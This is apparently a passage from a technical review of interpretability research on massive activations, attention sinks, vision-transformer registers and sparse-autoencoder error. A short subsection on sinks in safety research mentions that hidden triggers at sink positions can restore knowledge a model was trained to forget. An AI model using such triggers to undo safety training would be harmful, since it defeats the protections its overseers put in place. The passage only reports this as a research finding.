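where h is the normalised vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. If SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged, every output coordinate is a sum of products of two linear functions of h, so it grows with the square of h. For a few output coordinates k, a single term dominates that sum:

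MLP(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

The model's weights fix λ_k, and s is nearly the same for all of these coordinates. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, so (s · h)² equals d times the squared cosine between s and h. Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096, so with λ_k = 1, a cosine of 0.05 gives an output of about 10, while a cosine of 0.8 gives about 2,600. This explains why so few tokens have massive activations, and why the affected coordinates become large together and in nearly fixed proportions, which depend only on the values of λ_k.

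In Llama 2 7B, the amplifying block is the fourth of 64, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The massive activations then stay in the residual stream, because most later blocks add to these coordinates values that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Block 62 cancels the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

In the layers where the first token has massive activations, normalisation gives the next block almost the same vector whatever the first word is. In Llama 2 13B, the token's two massive activations average −1,278 and −788, while the median magnitude in the layer is about 0.4. The vector has 5,120 coordinates and a norm of about 1,500, so RMSNorm, without its learned scale, multiplies it by √5,120 / 1,500, or about 0.048. The two large coordinates become about −61 and −38, and a coordinate of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The small coordinates therefore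 contribute little to the result, and the large values vary by only about 1% between texts.

This constant vector is an easy target for attention. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each normalised vector. The score for token j is the dot product of the current token's query and token j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The first token's key depends on only a few coordinates, so it hardly changes from text to text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and the first token becomes a sink. If its score is 7 higher than each of the other 99 tokens' scores, it receives e⁷ / (e⁷ + 99), or about 92% of the attention. Other heads have queries closer to the ordinary keys, and these heads distribute attention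 by content.

### Disagreement about the trigger

Two other papers from 2026 give different accounts of what triggers the amplification. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) emphasises the normalisation step before the MLP block. In Qwen3 4B, massive activations appear in layer 7, where the normalisation step's learned scales make the first token's vector much longer than the others. This does not happen in earlier layers. The MLP block then amplifies the vector further. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP block is the main cause and that normalisation controls the size of the result.

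Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the learned scales as part of the weight matrices that follow. Their λ_k and s therefore already include the effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to normalisation. On this point, the two groups differ mainly in how they divide up the same computation.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, raise a more serious objection. They tested the assumption that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged and found that it roughly held in only one of six models. They argue that a single coordinate of the MLP block's input, coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B, controls whether massive activations appear. In one example, this coordinate was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other four. No other coordinate of the first token reached 2.

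To test the idea, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP block random vectors with a few large values. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1,742. Since the random vectors had no meaning, the experiment shows that a large value in coordinate 894 is enough to produce massive activations in this block.

They also derived that, as the value x of that coordinate grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector, which is a weighted mix of the columns of W_down. For coordinate 894, one column supplies almost the entire mix, and a few entries of that column are far larger than the rest. The same entries are therefore far larger than the rest in the output.

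Both accounts therefore involve an output that grows with the square of the input along one direction. In Mao and colleagues' account, that direction is a single coordinate, and SiLU passes some large inputs while setting others close to zero. Their evidence counts against the simplification used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, but not against the other steps in the process, from persistence in the residual stream to the nearly constant vector.

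Extreme activations can develop without the standard MLP design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model with a single linear layer in place of each MLP block, and another with attention blocks in place of all MLP blocks. The largest activations in these models reached 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, and built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

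### Training without massive activations or sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether a model needs massive activations and sinks by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They measured each model's perplexity (which is lower when the model predicts text better), its largest activation, and its sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are.

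| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
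| Gate on each head, set by the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Extra normalisation limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. It reduced the largest activation by 86% but left sinks almost as common as before, so sinks do not require massive activations. Computing the loss only on later positions made sinks much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. The gate suppressed both sinks and massive activations. Perplexity stayed close to 10.1 in every case.

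Other training choices moved the sink ratio and the largest activation in opposite directions. Training for twice as long raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and reduced the largest activation to 1,848. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%.

These results strongly support the team's view that the architecture causes the overlap, but they are weaker evidence that sinks and massive activations are useless, since a model without them may perform the same function in another way. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so it could stay the same while a rarer skill, such as learning from examples in the prompt, gets worse.

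### What removing them does to a trained model

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in trained models at the layer where they first appear, then measured perplexity on several text datasets and average accuracy on five tasks.

| Treatment of the massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
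|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four extreme activations to zero in Llama 2 7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text, while setting four ordinary activations to zero did not. Replacing the four extreme activations with their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect. The model's predictions therefore depend on these values being large, but not on the small differences in them between texts.

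A researcher who only replaced massive activations with their averages might therefore conclude that they don't matter, while one who only set them to zero might conclude that they hold important information about the text. The two tests measure different things, and for a study of what a model knows about a text, the result with averages is a good reason to ignore the massive values themselves. But the team did not replace the rest of the first token's vector, so the result does not cover its smaller coordinates.

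### A fixed bias or a way to do nothing

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret massive activations as biases, constants that a model adds regardless of its input. Attention blocks in these models have no such constants built in, so the model may store them on tokens with little meaning. The first token is especially suitable because every later token can attend to it. To test this, the team trained models with an attention mechanism that gave each head extra keys and values independent of the text. These models did not develop massive activations.

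The other common explanation is that a sink absorbs the attention that softmax forces a head to give out when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head gives the sink 92% of its attention. Its output is then

0.92 v_sink + 0.08 v_rest

where v_sink is the sink's value and v_rest is the weighted average of the other values. If v_sink is close to zero, the head adds very little to the residual stream and is effectively switched off. If v_sink is larger, the head adds almost the same vector each time, which is a bias.

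The gating experiments help separate these explanations. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor, so it can turn off a head directly. With one gate per head, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% when the factor depended on the current representation, but only to 41.3% when the factor was a learned constant for each head. Gates that depended only on the token's position or its initial embedding reduced the ratio to 41.1% and 31.1%, respectively. These results suggest that heads use sinks to adjust how much they contribute on each token, depending on context.

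This is compatible with the evidence for a bias, since the vector a sink supplies can be nearly constant while the attention to the sink varies. In the equation above, v_sink stays fixed, but the weight of 0.92 can change from one token to the next.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when only the last few words matter. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and that sinks became rare when the training loss left out early positions.

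Even in a trained model, sinks may be stronger than necessary. Shi and colleagues weakened sinks without removing them by masking some coordinates of the attention input that had large learned scales in the normalisation step. On a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9% without further training. The gain is small, but accuracy rose on all five. Shi and colleagues recommend weakening sinks but keeping them, because they think sinks play a useful role.

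### Catch, tag and release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks help the model mark groups of tokens, whereas in the accounts so far a sink carries almost no information about the text. In this account, a group of tokens first attends to the sink, and the head then adds the same vector to each of them as a tag. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, and deeper layers can use the tag to tell which tokens belong together.

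They demonstrate the idea with a small two-layer attention model whose task is to average the numbers after a separator. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), where the second coordinate holds the tag. The separator starts as (0, −s), and the construction becomes exact as s grows. In an example with s = 50, the sequence is 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, and the correct answer is 3, the average of 2 and 4.

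| Token | Vector before layer 1 | Vector after layer 1 | Attention from the last token in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −50) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 49) | ½ |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 49) | ½ |

In layer 1, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The last token, 4, has a score of 50 with the separator and at most 37 with any number, so it gives the separator nearly all of its attention. The 2 also attends almost entirely to the separator. The head reverses the sign of the separator's tag coordinate and adds the resulting 50 to the tag coordinates of the 2 and the 4. The 5 and the 9 come before the separator and cannot attend to it, so they get no tag. In layer 2, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large tag and averages their first coordinates, which gives (2 + 4) / 2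 = 3.

This construction proves that a sink can pass on useful information about the structure of a text. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the mechanism is necessary for tasks like averaging. But the theorem shows only that a particular set of weights produces the right answer. It doesn't rule out other weights that could do the same without a sink.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. In one head in layer 3, two groups of later tokens each attended to a different sink. The head's outputs clustered by the sink each token attended to, and similar clusters appeared in layer 17.

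The clusters in layer 3 are nearly inevitable, because tokens that put most of their attention on the same sink receive almost the same vector. The clusters in layer 17 are more informative, because they suggest that the tag persists for many layers. But the tokens in each group are near one another in the text and may share other properties, so the clusters alone do not show that the later layers use the tag.

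The team's evidence on function comes from pruning, which compresses a model by removing many of its weights. They used three methods, OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT, to remove 50% of the weights of Phi-3 Medium. OATS keeps an extra low-rank part of each weight matrix, which acts along only a few directions. In one layer, the sinks remained under OATS but disappeared when the team deleted this part from the attention weights. In another layer, a sink that remained under OATS disappeared under Wanda and SparseGPT.

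They then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with between zero and five solved examples in the prompt. The three models performed about equally with no examples, but the OATS model's lead grew as the number of examples increased. The SparseGPT model did not improve at all with more examples. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, but the evidence is indirect. The pruning methods change weights throughout the model, so OATS may preserve something else that matters for learning from examples.

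### Whether these accounts describe different sinks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations are right about the first token and that their own applies to later sinks. This is plausible because a fixed start marker has the same vector in every text, so a head that attends to it can only add the same vector in varying amounts. A later sink can contain information about the text before it. Only tokens after the sink can attend to it, so its tag can also mark the start of a new segment.

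However, some later sinks seem to resemble the first token too closely to label separate groups. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations become almost identical (cosine similarities close to 1). If a head receives nearly the same vector from the first token and a full stop, it computes nearly the same value for both. The resulting tag could show that a token attended to a sink, but not which one. The clusters in the Phi-3 Medium example were distinct, so the two sinks must have had different values in that head.

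Later sinks are therefore probably a mixed group. Some may be further copies of the first-token sink, while others keep enough of their own content to label a segment. Researchers could test this by comparing the values of all the sinks in one model, then removing the difference between two tags from the residual stream. If the model then got worse at learning from examples in the prompt, that would make it much clearer that deeper layers use the tags.

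The usual definition of a sink makes this question easy to miss. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies and define sinks by two properties: they receive extreme amounts of attention and contain little information. For the first property, they give the criterion

Σ_i A_ij > τ μ

where A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, and μ is the average total that a token receives. Every token gives out a total of one, so μ is always one. With τ = 1,000, a value they mention as an example, a token must receive as much attention as 1,000 average tokens, and no token in a shorter text can qualify. The criterion measures only attention. Researchers have to establish the lack of information separately, and it is exactly what the tagging account disputes for some sinks.

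A filter that drops only the start marker leaves later sinks in the data, along with any tags, which are part of ordinary tokens' vectors. A filter based on norms may also remove later sinks. The argument that the first token's vector is the same in every text does not justify removing them.

### Sinks in safety research

Su and colleagues list safety and robustness among the areas where researchers apply findings about sinks. Attention to sinks differs between harmful samples and samples that contain a refusal, and researchers have used this difference in a defence for fine-tuning. Other work has found that hidden triggers at sink positions can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget.

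An SAE trained without the first token has not been tested on the vector at that position, but safety researchers can still study the sink. They can record how much attention each head gives it from every later token, since attention weights do not depend on the SAE. They can also compare the start marker's vector before and after fine-tuning. Within each version of the model, that vector is the same at a given layer whatever text follows, so one short run per version is enough.

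## High-norm patch tokens in vision transformers

Some vision transformers also produce tokens with extreme activations. They appear among the image patches, at positions that vary between images, so a rule such as "drop the first token" can't remove them. Researchers first noticed them as a defect in attention maps. The standard fix is to give the model extra tokens, which are left out of those maps.

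### Bright spots in the background

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Most of these models also have a class (CLS) token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Tasks that depend on location, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, use the patches' final vectors. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in a language model.

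Researchers often plot how much attention the CLS token pays to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads, to see which parts of an image matter to a model. Ideally, the main object is bright and the background is dark. But in many models, a few patches of sky or blank wall are the brightest. Suppose five background patches each receive 10% of the attention and the other 251 patches share the remaining 50%, about 0.2% each. An object patch that receives 1%, five times that average, would be only a tenth as bright as each of the five background patches.

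Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to tokens with unusually long vectors. They mainly studied DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels. In the giant version, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. These tokens tended to occur on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, as in a plain background.

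The team then trained linear probes on single tokens from the giant model. Two probes tested for local information, and the others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen patch.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
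| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token from an empty piece of background could thus be used to identify an aircraft nearly as well as the CLS token, but it had lost much of the information about its own patch.

Darcet and colleagues used the word "artifacts" for the flaws that high-norm tokens cause in feature maps. They hypothesised that large, well-trained models recognise redundant patches and reuse those tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They objected to this behaviour only because it happens in patch tokens, which then lose local information that other tasks need.

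Wang, Zhang and Salzmann disputed that these tokens hold anything specific to the image, since their vectors are almost identical across images. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed how the vectors can be almost identical and still carry information about the image. They examined a token of the same kind in the giant DINOv2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few outlier dimensions dominate that number, and the normalisation step before the attention block shrinks them. The other dimensions can still differ between images, and a probe can read them.

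### Registers

Darcet and colleagues fixed the problem of high-norm patch tokens by adding a few input tokens, called registers, that carry no image content. Registers start from learned values and take part in every layer like any other token. After the last layer, the user discards them and keeps the CLS and patch tokens.

The team trained three kinds of model with registers: DINOv2, OpenCLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and DeiT-III (which learns from category labels). The high-norm patches disappeared in all three. A single register was enough to clear the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. The team also tested a method that locates objects by comparing patch vectors. On one standard dataset, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

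Adding registers moved the high-norm vectors from the patches to the registers, along with the information they held. In one comparison on the aircraft task, a high-norm patch from a model without registers gave an accuracy of 73.3%. In a model with one register, the register gave 71.1% and an ordinary patch only 14.5%.

### Moving the high norms in a finished model

Retraining a model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this by looking for the neurons that create the high-norm vectors. In one OpenCLIP model, high norms appear after the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches.

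To find such neurons automatically, the team scored every neuron n in the layers up to the point where high norms emerge:

r_n = (1/M) Σ_I (1/|O_I|) Σ_{p in O_I} a_n(I, p)

Here M is the number of images, O_I is the set of high-norm patches in image I, and a_n(I, p) is the neuron's activation on patch p. The score is the neuron's average activation on high-norm patches. The team kept the 10 highest-scoring neurons in OpenCLIP and the 45 highest-scoring in DINOv2 Large, and called them register neurons.

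They then reran the model, changing only these neurons. They set each neuron to its highest activation across all tokens at one token of their choice, and to zero at every other token. The chosen token acquired a high norm and drew the CLS token's attention. Random neurons did not have this effect, even when set to the same high values. This is good evidence that the register neurons determine where the high norms appear.

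Jiang and colleagues also moved the activity to a token outside the image. They appended this token, which they call a test-time register, as a vector of zeros. The table compares three versions of DINOv2 Large.

| Version | Tokens with high norms | ImageNet accuracy of a probe on such a token | Objects located correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Background patches | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Trained with registers | Registers | 83.1% | 56.2% |
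| Test-time register | The appended token | 84.5% | 53.8% |

For comparison, a probe on an ordinary patch from the centre of the image reached 73.3%. The untrained token therefore took on the high norm and the information about the whole image. The patches became almost as useful for locating objects as in the retrained model.

Deleting the activity, unlike moving it, greatly reduced accuracy. When the team set the register neurons to zero on all tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, fixed at a test-time register's averages over 1,000 images. This restored accuracy to 71.3% without high-norm tokens in any layer.

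Similarly, setting massive activations in Llama 2 to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their averages did no harm. A probe can predict the image's category from a high-norm token, but this doesn't show that the model needs to get the category from that token. This vision transformer classified images just as well with a constant in the token's place, so either it doesn't need the token's image-specific content for this task, or other tokens hold the same content.

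High-norm tokens also matter in models that combine a vision transformer with a language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vision transformer in LLaVA 7B produced three to five image tokens per picture with norms above 100. The language model gave them about seven times as much attention as the other image tokens. With only these tokens as visual input, LLaVA did well on questions about the overall scene, while removing them helped with questions about details. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms of a related model to a test-time register and withheld that register from the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. This is compatible with the results of Luo and colleagues, because an average over mixed tasks could hide opposite effects.

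### Which claims hold in other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2023 experiments and extends them to more models, including PVT and Swin, which process an image at several scales.

| Original claim | DINOv2 giant | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Spots on attention maps are high-norm tokens | Confirmed | DINOv2 Large has spots without high norms |
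| High norms emerge in large models | Confirmed | Some small models have them too, such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S |
| They occur on redundant patches | Confirmed | True of OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but not of PVT-b2 |
| They hold more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do | Confirmed | True of OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but the reverse in PVT-b2 |
| Registers clear the map without lowering accuracy | Confirmed | Accuracy also rose slightly in the three smaller DINOv2 models |

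Two of the disagreements may be smaller than they look. The size limit that Darcet and colleagues found applied to DINOv2, and they had also reported high-norm tokens in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. Jiang and colleagues observed that the largest patch norms in DINOv2 Large drop in the last layer, where Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them, so some of the spots could belong to tokens that still had high norms one layer earlier.

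High-norm patches lose local information less uniformly than the original paper suggests. In OpenCLIP-B, they were worse than ordinary patches for reconstructing pixels, but a probe identified their exact position slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%). In PVT-b2, the probe identified the position of high-norm patches every time. Generalising from DINOv2 to all vision transformers is therefore risky.

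For its probes, the reassessment counted the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model as outliers, so it labeled some tokens as outliers even in DINOv2 Small, whose feature maps show no artifacts. In that model, a probe classified images with 57.0% accuracy from the top 2% and 55.6% from the rest, compared with 68.3% and 50.0% in the giant model. The top 2% in the small model are probably ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors.

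### An SAE study of registers and high-norm patches

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used a similar rule in the same small model. They trained one SAE on registers in layer 8, one on high-norm patches from the version without registers, and one on all tokens of each version. For each image, they set the five most active latents to zero, decoded the result and measured the drop in cosine similarity between the original and altered patch representations. They repeated this with the five least active latents.

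| Tokens that the SAE covers | Drop without the five most active latents | Drop without the five least active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register latents are about 150 times as important for stable representations as latents from high-norm patches. They also infer from a vision-language model's descriptions of the latents that registers carry high-level concepts, while high-norm patches store texture and background.

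The right-hand column casts doubt on the first conclusion. If the 48.17% measured how important the strongest latents are, removing the weakest should do much less damage, but it did 98% as much. Varma and colleagues agree that the main cause is not which latents are removed. They found that replacing one register with an average hardly changed the similarity, while replacing two reduced it to about 0.50. They suggest that the registers form a shared buffer, which fails once an intervention exceeds its spare capacity.

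The SAE itself could also explain the similar drops. According to the summary of the training runs, exactly six latents fire on each token, although the method section describes an L1 penalty, which would not fix the number. If the five weakest latents are chosen from those six, they share at least four with the five strongest, so similar drops are unsurprising. If they are chosen from latents already at zero, removing them changes nothing, and the entire 47% drop comes from replacing the registers with the SAE's reconstruction, which is poor (its cosine similarity to the original is about 0.63). Inserting the reconstruction without removing any latents would show how much of the drop comes from the reconstruction alone.

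The team selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm, the share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the giant DINOv2. But neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found real outliers in the small version. We can therefore infer little about the tokens that spoil attention maps in larger models from the 0.31% drop for high-norm patches or from the theory about texture.

Even the comparison with the controls is uncertain. About 6 of the 256 patches were selected. If the control without registers altered every patch, it changed about 42 times as many tokens for a drop only twice as large. The drop per altered patch would then be about twenty times as large for the selected tokens as for the control tokens.

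The study does support the claim that the model is sensitive to changes in its registers. The control is further evidence of this, since the drop was twelve times as large in the model with registers. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only one layer of the small model.

A better selection rule is to set a threshold on the norm in models known to have outliers. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with three versions of CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based. They cut two overlapping crops from each image, shifted by one patch, so that the shared patches had identical pixels. The high-norm tokens often appeared at different patches in the two crops, so a patch's content alone doesn't determine whether its token has a high norm.

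The team also ranked SAE latents by how far their activity moved between the two crops. In CLIP-B/16, the group whose activity moved most had an average activation of 83.45 on high-norm patches and 1.66 on the others. Subtracting this group from the final patch vectors raised a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 75.5%, while subtracting the stable group lowered it to 64.9%.

Ro and colleagues subtracted the latents on high-norm patches after the model had finished its computation, so the test shows only that a newly trained classifier can work without them, not that the latents are dispensable. When Jiang and colleagues intervened while a similar model was running, the loss was almost 16 points.

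### What registers hold

If registers take over the role of high-norm patches, researchers who discard the registers lose any information in them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 Base with four registers. Some register-specific latents responded to lighting and motion blur, which are properties of a whole image rather than of any object in it.

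In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tested whether such information is useful by training decoders to rebuild an image from the final vectors of DINOv2 or its successor, DINOv3. Such decoders normally receive only the patch vectors. Adding the vectors of the four registers lowered the FID, a measure of how much the rebuilt images differ statistically from the originals, by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3.

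The team then kept an image's patches fixed and swapped in registers from a recoloured copy. The average colour of the rebuilt image moved about halfway towards that of the copy, so the decoder relies on the registers for colour. However, a small network could predict the registers from the patches well enough to improve generated images, although the real registers gave more accurate reconstructions. Much of what the registers hold is therefore also available in the patches, but in a form that is harder to use.

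### What a clean patch map omits

Registers remove high-norm patch tokens, but measurements by Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) suggest that some information about the main object still spreads into background patches. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, they checked how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the box around the main object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% for one with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. They argue that training on whole-image goals encourages the model to spread information about the object into background patches, and that high norms are only a late symptom of this.

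For the high norms and the computation that goes with them, the evidence points to relocation. Lappe and Giese examined how this affects attention maps. If we leave out the CLS token's attention to itself, its attention output in the last layer is a sum of two parts:

o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j

Here a is an attention weight and v is the token's value vector. A patch map shows only the weights in the first part. If the registers receive 80% of the attention, the map shows how the other 20% is distributed among the patches. With a rescaled colour range, it looks the same as if the patches had received all the attention.

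Lappe and Giese tested how much patches and registers each contribute to the CLS token's output by letting it attend only to one or the other and comparing the result with the normal output. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the giant version, the patches alone reproduced it poorly, and the registers alone came much closer. For one image, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. The attention map for that image was clean, but it showed only how the patches were weighted in a contribution almost unrelated to the full output. The gap was smaller for some other images.

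This problem remains in a model without registers. In the giant DINOv2 without them, the residual stream carries forward the CLS token's vector from the previous layer, which makes up most of its final vector. The last layer's attention to patches adds only small corrections. Researchers usually plot this last layer, but the model has already gathered the information about the whole image in earlier layers.

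A clean patch map from a large model with registers therefore leaves out a computation that still takes place. Researchers can check how much is missing by adding up the CLS token's attention to the registers. They need to check each image separately, because in the giant DINOv2 the share of attention that goes to patches ranges from almost none to most of it, depending on the image.

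## What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

An SAE's active latents never add up exactly to the activation, so it leaves something out of every token, while a patch map leaves out only the attention paid to a handful of registers. Most studies report the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, as a single number and then discuss only the latents.

One practical reason to set the error aside is that it is harder to label than a latent. A latent has a fixed direction and a set of texts on which it fires, so a researcher can read those texts and suggest a label. The error is a different vector on every token and has no such set of texts. Researchers could also hope that the error consisted only of features that did not fit into the dictionary, in which case a larger dictionary would eventually remove it.

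### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues found evidence against that hope when they measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow. For SAEs with n latents, they fitted a curve of the form

error = α n^β + e

Since β is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the constant e stays the same. The team saw no obvious reason to expect such a constant, but including it made the fit much better. On GPT-4, e also depended on k, the number of latents active on each token. In the fitted formula, e is about 20% of the variance for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128.

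Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise. They also trained SAEs on random Gaussian data to see the effect of noise. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the exponent β was about −0.04 on that data and −0.26 on GPT-2 activations, so doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on GPT-2. If activations contained some noise, the error curve would flatten much as the real one does.

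Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

The fit gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. According to the survey, the fitted constant is not a proven limit. It is extrapolated far beyond the size of any trained dictionary, and another method of finding features might get below it.

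The remaining error can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. On a scale where setting those activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the model's performance with the reconstructions scored 98.2%. But the altered GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

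### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues made the error itself their object of study. They call all of the unexplained variance "dark matter", a broader use of the term than Olah's, which covered rare features. They used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They fitted a vector a so that a·x predicts the squared length of the error, ‖x − x̂‖². This explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in that length, depending on the model, layer and SAE.
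2. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx predicts the error vector itself. This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates.
3. They called Bx the linear error and the rest of the error vector the nonlinear error.

Both predictions also include a constant offset. The activation is then a sum of three parts:

x = x̂ + linear error + nonlinear error

Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and a linear map can predict half of that, so the nonlinear error is 10% of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves only 15% unexplained and a linear map can predict a third of that, the total error is smaller but the nonlinear error is still 10%.

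In the middle layers of both Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs had less linear error at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, even for individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. Since adding latents to a dictionary mainly reduces the linear error, the features that smaller dictionaries lack are probably in the linear error.

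The example assumes that we know what share of the error's total variance is linear. According to the survey, an average over coordinates can differ from that share, because it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. A score of 50% therefore does not always mean that half of the error is linear.

Engels and colleagues used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of every text. They did this to keep position from influencing the results, because Lieberum and colleagues had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This filter removes about a fifth of the tokens, including the first token of each text, which has massive activations. It would remove all of a prompt shorter than 200 tokens, so the results may not carry over to the short prompts that interpretability researchers often study.

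### Why the error's size is predictable

A linear function can predict the squared length of the error surprisingly well. One explanation is that the error contains many features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose two such features have perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂ of length one, and always have strengths 3 and 2 when present. The probe a = 3y₁ + 2y₂ then gives 9 if only the first feature is present, 4 if only the second is, and 13 if both are, which are exactly the squared lengths. The match becomes approximate if the strengths vary or the directions overlap, but a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should still have a fairly predictable length.

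In most layers, the full activation predicted the size of the error much better than the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss did. In the first few layers, though, the token's identity was a better predictor.

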